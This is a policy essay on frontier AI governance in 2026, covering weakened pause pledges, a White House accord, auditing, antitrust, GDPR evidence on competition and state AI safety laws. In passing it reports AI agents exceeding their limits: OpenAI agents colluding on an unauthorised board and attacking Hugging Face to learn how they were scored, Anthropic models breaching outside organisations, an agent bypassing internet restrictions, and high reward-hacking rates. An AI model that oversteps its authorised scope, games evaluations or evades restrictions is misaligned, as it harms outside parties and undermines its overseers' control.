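The grades partly reflect the institute's own outlook. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, though, and both studies rank the same four companies at or near the top.

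Only four of the index's 37 indicators are benchmarks of how safely the models themselves behave, and the study of the 2023 commitments has none. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing its own tests of model behaviour in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet two other Google models were the hardest to manipulate with instructions hidden in the material they were processing. A company's overall grade is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

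### What happened when the promises became costly

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the highest-rated framework in both comparisons. Its most demanding promise was to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

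A reasonable argument for the change is that Anthropic may lose customers and influence without making the public much safer if it pauses while a less careful rival carries on. But the promise was useful mainly because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, and it now lapses when competition is closest.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Around the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for being able to slow or pause development across the industry, on the condition that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the institute's index suggests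 the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

A rule about releasing models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing the model internally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

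The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's safeguards had therefore failed to contain the agents. Days before the attack, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models inside the company before it used them widely.

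Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Both companies then stopped some of their work, although no law required them to. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

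In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says OpenAI stopped the run. The company also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. AP instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

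On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

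The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that a company can restrain itself. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and kept the model from customers, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure, even though it was competing closely with Anthropic. The August pauses are weaker evidence because they came after outsiders had already suffered breaches. They do show that a company may pause without having promised to, so restraint was still possible after the pledges were weakened.

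Self-interest and legal pressure may partly explain this restraint. A model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell and could expose its developer to lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was also investigating leading developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

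OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. For customers, shelving GPT-6.1 meant a delay of a few months at most.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after the GPT-6.1 news, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised to put in place:

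1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and corrects any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company corrects what they find.

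The promise about hacking covers what happened at Hugging Face. The accord also improves on the 2023 commitments by regularly involving an outsider and the board in checking the company's work. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, since NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. By contrast, INPO, the nuclear industry's body, could grade every plant on the same scale because it inspected them all. If six AI companies use six auditors and different tests, they could all receive favourable reports that nobody can compare.

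Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026) and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The text says only that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

Emil Michael, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, expects the government to use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato objects that no one has said which agency judges whether companies are keeping to the accord, or what would count as failure. Such a threat is a poor substitute for enforceable safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant for breaking rules that its owner knew in advance,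 whereas an AI company facing an undefined threat may put its effort into pleasing officials.

Breaking the accord could also bring an indirect penalty from the FTC. The agency's current investigation covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it might act against a company that falsely told customers it followed the accord. The accord's vague wording would make such a case difficult. The risk of a case also gives companies a reason to keep future promises vague, since a precise promise is easier to prove broken.

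Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

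The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but hiring an auditor does not show that a model is safe. Outside certification of Responsible Care's members had no discernible effect on their average emissions. A more useful sign would be a published case of a company delaying or changing a model because of an auditor's finding.

### Amodei's "race to the top" and Karpf's reply

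Amodei's case for voluntary action, the "Race to the Top", relies on pressure from recruits rather than penalties. He also argues that competitors can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, and that detailed public accounts of risk help society oversee the companies. He admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

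The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this tension undermines Anthropic's strategy, because competitors try to match the company's pace as well as its safety practices. If those practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, the public gets faster development with inadequate safeguards.

Events in 2026 give each of them some support. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. But four leading developers weakened their promises to pause, some of them because of their competitors. Competition can spread a practice that recruits admire and that puts little burden on a company, but it is less likely to preserve one that could make the company lose its lead.

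In a sentence that Zvi quotes, Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Amodei's main answer to the problem of hidden information is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. He took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

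Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the comparison leaves out the government mandate and large fines that make bank supervision work. He also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they sit beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If the companies or their investors pay them competitive salaries, they are hardly independent. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

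Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere, but says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. This second claim was an overstatement, at least by November, when Amodei published the sentence on self-regulation and proposed binding rules. Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

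METR's report on Hugging Face shows that outside investigators can still be useful. It revealed embarrassing details about OpenAI's agents that few outsiders could have discovered. But it appeared more than a month after the attack, and METR could not order OpenAI to change anything.

Evaluators have also received less access than companies promised. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, but Zvi writes that the companies are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. That concern is legitimate, since an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor, but a law could address it by combining a right of access with penalties for leaks. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides how much access is reasonable.

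### Antitrust law and the companies outside the accord

AI companies that agree on safety measures can get into legal trouble, because antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and a joint pause can look like one. If two leading developers agreed to delay their next models for three months, they might reduce the risk of an accident, but customers would also have to wait for better products while both companies kept selling the old ones. The agreement could serve both to improve safety and to protect profits, and a court would have difficulty telling which purpose mattered more.

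Felstead (2025) discusses this problem and milder forms of cooperation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Companies could test one another's models, tell each other about incidents, share safety methods, or pool computing power for safety research. His legal concerns include restrictions on output, price-fixing, dividing up the market and exchanging commercially sensitive information. A pause comes closest to a restriction on output. A report that an agent has escaped its test environment is less of a problem, provided it does not reveal the company's launch plans.

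Fear of an antitrust lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating on safety even where a court would allow it. US antitrust agencies published guidance on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew it in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which forms of joint safety work were legal. Felstead proposes new official guidance or a safe harbour that would legally protect specified kinds of cooperation.

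The accord does not solve this problem, because it is not a statute and cannot exempt the companies from antitrust law. It also commits them to meeting regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns and says that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Conditional promises to pause raise the same problem. A company can slow down on its own, but offering to slow down if its rivals do is closer to proposing an agreement.

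A public authority could avoid some of the difficulty by ordering a pause itself or approving the terms in advance. Hanley and Rao suspect that safety talks might serve as cover for a cartel, which is a reason to keep any exemption narrow and have officials attend the meetings.

Many companies do not attend those meetings. Eleven of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments did not sign the accord, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which received some of the lowest grades in the July index, did not sign it either. The accord may affect its six signatories, but it does not restrain these competitors, so it does little to relieve the pressure that Anthropic cited when it weakened its promise to pause.

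Smaller developers that stay outside the accord avoid the immediate cost of an auditor and a board committee. They may be at a disadvantage later if Congress turns standards written by six large companies into law, because those companies could choose procedures that suit their own size and way of working. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. Small developers were already complaining about exclusion before the accord. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. Developers cannot prepare to meet a standard they are not allowed to read, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the government's secrecy.

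## What the GDPR did to competition among technology firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a privacy law that small technology firms must follow, with few exemptions for size, whereas small AI developers can stay out of the White House accord. The GDPR applies to any firm in the EU that handles personal data, and to any foreign firm that offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Economists have measured its effects on competition in unusual detail.

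Under the GDPR, firms may collect only the personal data they need. They must protect it, report breaches, and let people see, correct and delete their data. Regulators generally expect firms to get users' consent for online tracking. The largest fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Before the GDPR, national maximums ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Since every firm faced the same deadline, researchers can compare markets just before and just after it. The comparison becomes less reliable over the following months as other things change, and there is no clean control group because many firms outside the law's reach complied anyway.

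### Websites and their vendors

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos, and these vendors often process data about the visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors of 27,303 popular websites. They scanned the sites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors' servers the browser contacted. Within a week of the GDPR deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%. The use of advertising vendors fell the most, by 24%.

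The remaining market was more concentrated. To see how this happens, suppose websites hold 100 contracts with six vendors and a new rule leads them to cancel 20.

| | Contracts before | Share before | Contracts after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor | 50 | 50% | 48 | 60% |
| Four small vendors, each | 10 | 10% | 8 | 10% |
| Fifth small vendor | 10 | 10% | 0 (closes) | 0% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | | 3,000 | | 4,000 |

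Before the rule, the index is 50² plus five times 10², or 3,000. Afterwards it is 60² plus four times 10², or 4,000. The index rises even though the large vendor has lost business, because its competitors have lost proportionally more. If every vendor had lost 20% of its contracts, the index would have stayed at 3,000.

Few vendors closed after the GDPR took effect. The largest one to disappear from mainly European sites had served only 101 of them. Concentration rose because small vendors lost a bigger share of their customers than Google and Facebook did. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78% of sites to 72%. But sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The combined share of Google's services in all connections between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%.

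Across all vendors, the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, but both values are very low on a scale that runs to 10,000. They are low partly because Johnson and colleagues pooled vendors that do not compete, such as suppliers of fonts and of advertising, and counted each Google service as a separate vendor. The figures for single categories are more informative. The index rose by 88 points in advertising and by 239 in visitor measurement, where Google already dominated. American regulators used an increase of 100 points as a threshold for scrutinising mergers.

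In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues found a much smaller change. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after it, and treated all of Google's services as one company. Google's share rose only 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, and the index rose 16 points from 951. The shares in Johnson and colleagues' study, calculated in the same way, imply a rise of nearly 190 points from Google alone.

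The two studies found effects in the same direction, but the sizes differ about tenfold. One likely reason is that Peukert and colleagues' main data came from servers in California, and websites did not always treat American visitors as they treated Europeans. Data from the simulated French user probably better reflect what happened in Europe. Peukert and colleagues also found that Google gained share in advertising and visitor measurement, where personal data matters most, and lost some in video and content delivery.

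By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall concentration index had returned to about their starting levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The law may still have been having an effect, because websites' use of vendors had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline and might have kept growing without it.

Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but did not fine it until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues studied two later occasions when websites had reason to expect stricter treatment: a revision of the industry's consent standard in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Both times, websites cut vendors and concentration rose again.

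### Why websites kept the largest vendors

So few vendors closed that compliance costs cannot have caused much of this by driving them out of business. The websites' own caution probably mattered more. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for a vendor's violation. A site that cannot check how a vendor handles data can reduce its risk by dropping that vendor, or by choosing one with the lawyers and money to deal with regulators. Websites may also have kept Google because its product was better. Neither study had data on prices or quality, so neither can separate the two reasons.

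Johnson and colleagues found little sign that consent favoured large firms, although economists had also expected this effect because people might agree more readily to a name they recognise. The index rose by 25 points both among sites with a known tool for consent or cookie notices and among sites without one. Few sites showed visitors a list of vendors, so visitors had little chance to favour Google.

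Uneven enforcement gave firms more reason to be cautious. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Decarolis and Firullo write in *Unlocking growth* that the authorities also interpreted the law differently, which left firms uncertain about what it required. A website that does not know what a regulator will accept has some reason to choose the most widely used vendor.

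Under the GDPR, sites with a small European audience cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect the reason is that the possible fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European readers risks as much as one with many but earns less from those readers. Some sites, including those of the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, blocked Europeans altogether, but the researchers found only 42 that did so among the 27,303 sites they studied.

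The law created business for some newcomers. Websites needed software to ask for consent, and *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that the number of suppliers grew from fewer than 20 before the GDPR to 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had served more than 40% of websites using such software, but it quickly lost ground to entrants such as Cookiebot and OneTrust.

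### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

Compliance costs seem to have mattered much more for mobile apps, which often earn little. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and had fallen by almost a million by the end of 2018. The rate of new app releases fell by 47%.

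In a survey of 650 German developers, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs, such as legal advice and data protection officers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The apps that closed probably had few users, because a developer knows what an existing app earns and will not pay to bring it into compliance if it earns almost nothing. The apps that were never launched may be a greater loss, because developers cannot predict which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, which suggests that the rule also discouraged apps many people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the rule would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from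 apps by 32%, before counting any gain in privacy.

It is less certain that the GDPR caused all this. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group, probably overestimated the number of apps that the law removed, and neglected other explanations. For instance, apps would also disappear if Google cleaned up its store. Janßen and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because launches on Apple's App Store also fell by about half, which a change at Google would not explain. But that comparison covers only new apps, so the estimate that a third of existing apps left because of the GDPR is the weaker of the two findings.

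### Investment in new companies

In their 2021 article *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European technology companies with investment in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, European companies received fewer and smaller investments than the comparison would predict. The gap was widest for companies that were newer, worked with data or sold to consumers.

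Estimates of the GDPR's effect on venture investment vary with the version of the research. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) cites an early draft that found 18% fewer deals. A later report by two of the economists found that the monthly number of deals fell 26% and the average amount raised per deal fell 34%, according to DCI's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports a 36% drop relative to other countries.

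These falls are measured relative to investment elsewhere, not to Europe's own earlier level. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* explains that European investment was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018, while investment elsewhere rose by 50%. If both start at 100 and only investment elsewhere rises to 150, Europe ends up a third below the level it would have reached by keeping pace. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that European investment would otherwise have grown as much as investment elsewhere.

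That assumption is open to doubt, because Europe's venture capital industry was already much smaller than America's. Over the past decade, annual investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Still, a general European weakness would not obviously do the most harm to companies that depend on personal data. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019), in *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*, also found a larger drop where the lead investor was in a different state or union from the company. Distant investors may have found it harder to judge whether a young company complied. Fewer deals for start-ups mean fewer potential challengers to established firms, though they do not by themselves show that those firms gained.

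### The privacy gained in return

None of these studies weighs the value of privacy against the loss of competition, but they do contain some evidence of a gain in privacy. Peukert and colleagues found that European websites with European audiences immediately reduced their use of cookie-setting outside domains by about 10%, and that the earlier upward trend did not resume. Changes to the Safari and Firefox browsers in autumn 2018 may have contributed to a further fall later that year.

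The evidence on apps is weaker. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, but this was partly the continuation of an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on the distribution of third-party trackers across apps in the British Play Store. A later review, *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), concludes that websites embedded fewer trackers after the law, but the structure of the tracking industry hardly changed.

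Personal data may also have become concentrated among fewer companies. The concentration index rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 6% among the others. If so, a visitor's data reaches fewer companies, as the law intended, but Google and Facebook hold a larger share of the data that websites still pass on.

### What carries over to AI safety rules

The clearest lesson is that exempting small firms from paperwork would not have helped a small advertising vendor keep a website as a customer if the website feared being held responsible for the vendor's mistakes. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to free organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their data processing unless the processing was likely to be high-risk. The existing exemption stopped at 250 employees and had broader exceptions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed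 further changes to reduce paperwork, including requiring fewer reports of data breaches.

AI developers could face the same problem. A hospital that is liable for its AI system's errors, for example, may choose OpenAI over a start-up even if the start-up is exempt from every safety duty, and perhaps because of that exemption. A law could reduce this effect by stating how developers and customers divide the liability, and by giving small developers a cheap way to show that their systems meet the standard.

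The findings on apps apply to small companies that build products on other firms' models, because a modest fixed cost can stop them from trying a product that might have succeeded. But the findings apply poorly to frontier models. The AI laws now in force mostly put their heaviest safety duties on the largest developers, whereas the GDPR applied even to the maker of a free app with a hundred users.

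The GDPR made it riskier to pass data between companies than to use it within one, which favors a firm like Google that offers many services itself. A requirement to test AI models before release would not inherently favor companies with many products in this way, but a rule restricting how developers share training data or users' conversations might.

After the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors, and the vendor market became more concentrated. Both effects faded while regulators issued no fines, then returned when enforcement looked likely. If an AI safety law seems to leave competition untouched in its first year, the reason may be that developers have not yet had to comply with it.

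## AI laws that bind only the largest developers

Legislators writing AI safety rules have mostly tried to spare small firms by setting a size threshold, usually based on the computing power used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations. The American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach it, so at $2 an hour the training would cost about $140 million. A developer that can afford this is unlikely to be ruined by the cost of writing a safety plan.

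### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation.

Before training a model covered by the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, according to a summary by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill's text would also have let the attorney general read the full protocol,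 which the developer would have had to keep until five years after withdrawing the model.

Open-weight developers worried most about the rules on fine-tuning, which means training a model further, usually on a small set of specialised data. The bill made a fine-tuner responsible for the resulting model only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible, as Zvi explained in *Guide to SB 1047*.

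Suppose a laboratory spends $150 million training a model and publishes its weights. Someone else then spends $50,000 removing the refusal training, and a terrorist uses the altered model in an attack. The person who altered the model would have had no obligations under the bill, but the state could have fined the laboratory if its failure to take reasonable care had materially enabled the attack. Since a company cannot prevent such tampering once it has published the weights, reasonable care might have meant keeping them private.

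The bill would have restricted open-weight models less than many of its critics feared. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and a court would probably have asked whether the harm would have happened without the developer's model. No open-weight model of the time reached the threshold, as the largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The bill was mainly a threat to future releases, and it would have affected Meta's before any small laboratory's.

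Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, wrote that SB 1047 would harm American innovation. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), so it would have had to spend more than 40% of that on one model before the bill applied to it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The opposition from most of the largest developers suggests that they did not expect the bill to favor them.

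In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) gave a different reason for rejecting the bill. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. His point about small models is serious, but it supports regulating more developers, which most of the bill's opponents did not want.

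### The three state laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting any company that controls it or that it controls. A large company therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI lab into a small subsidiary.

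Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

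Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty, even if they neglect the lighter duties that apply to them.

SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, though that part depends on funding from the legislature. If the state builds it, CalCompute might help a new developer more than any exemption from paperwork. The law's safety duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

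New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. Distillation uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

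Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes some remaining differences between the New York and California laws. Frontier developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can write further rules, a broad power that California's agency lacks. Large frontier developers must register with the office before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, and must help pay the office's running costs.

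Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, added a yearly audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that from 2028 each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to assess whether it has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

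OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. My Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that legislators later clarified who may act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. They did so partly in response to Anthropic's concerns, so a large developer influenced the terms of its own audit. Small competitors don't have to undergo the audit, so the danger is that Anthropic made it too easy to pass, rather than too expensive for them.

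| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Safety plan | Before training | Published framework | Published framework | Published framework |
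| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 2025; audits 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

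The maximum penalties have shrunk. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $14 million for a $140 million training run. The later laws cap penalties at $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue. Such a firm has more to fear from the publicity, or from a plaintiff who uses the violation in a lawsuit.

### California's rules for auditors

California does not require frontier developers to undergo audits. Legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier version of SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In a letter the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the present system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with too few standards for audits or auditors' conduct. Their complaint is reasonable, although they represent companies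 that would pay for audits. An audit by someone who does not know how to test a frontier model costs money and may falsely reassure people.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a more trustworthy auditing profession. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. The final text lets these auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit under the state's criteria counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

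AB 1405 regulates auditors who check compliance with state law. The state must open a public register of them by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Auditors may not work for a client in which they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not negotiate for or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Legislators dropped that waiting period, which would have addressed Karpf's worry that evaluators will seek jobs at the companies they check.

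The two laws could help a small developer, because a hospital that hesitates to buy from a start-up might accept an assessment by a state-designated auditor. But if hospitals come to expect an assessment from every supplier, the voluntary assessment will become a fixed cost of selling to them. Much depends on the price of an assessment, and scarce auditors will be expensive. Illinois's first audits will also begin a year before California has to open its register.

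### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU AI Act reaches smaller developers than the American laws do. Its duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

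The Act's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Above that level, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

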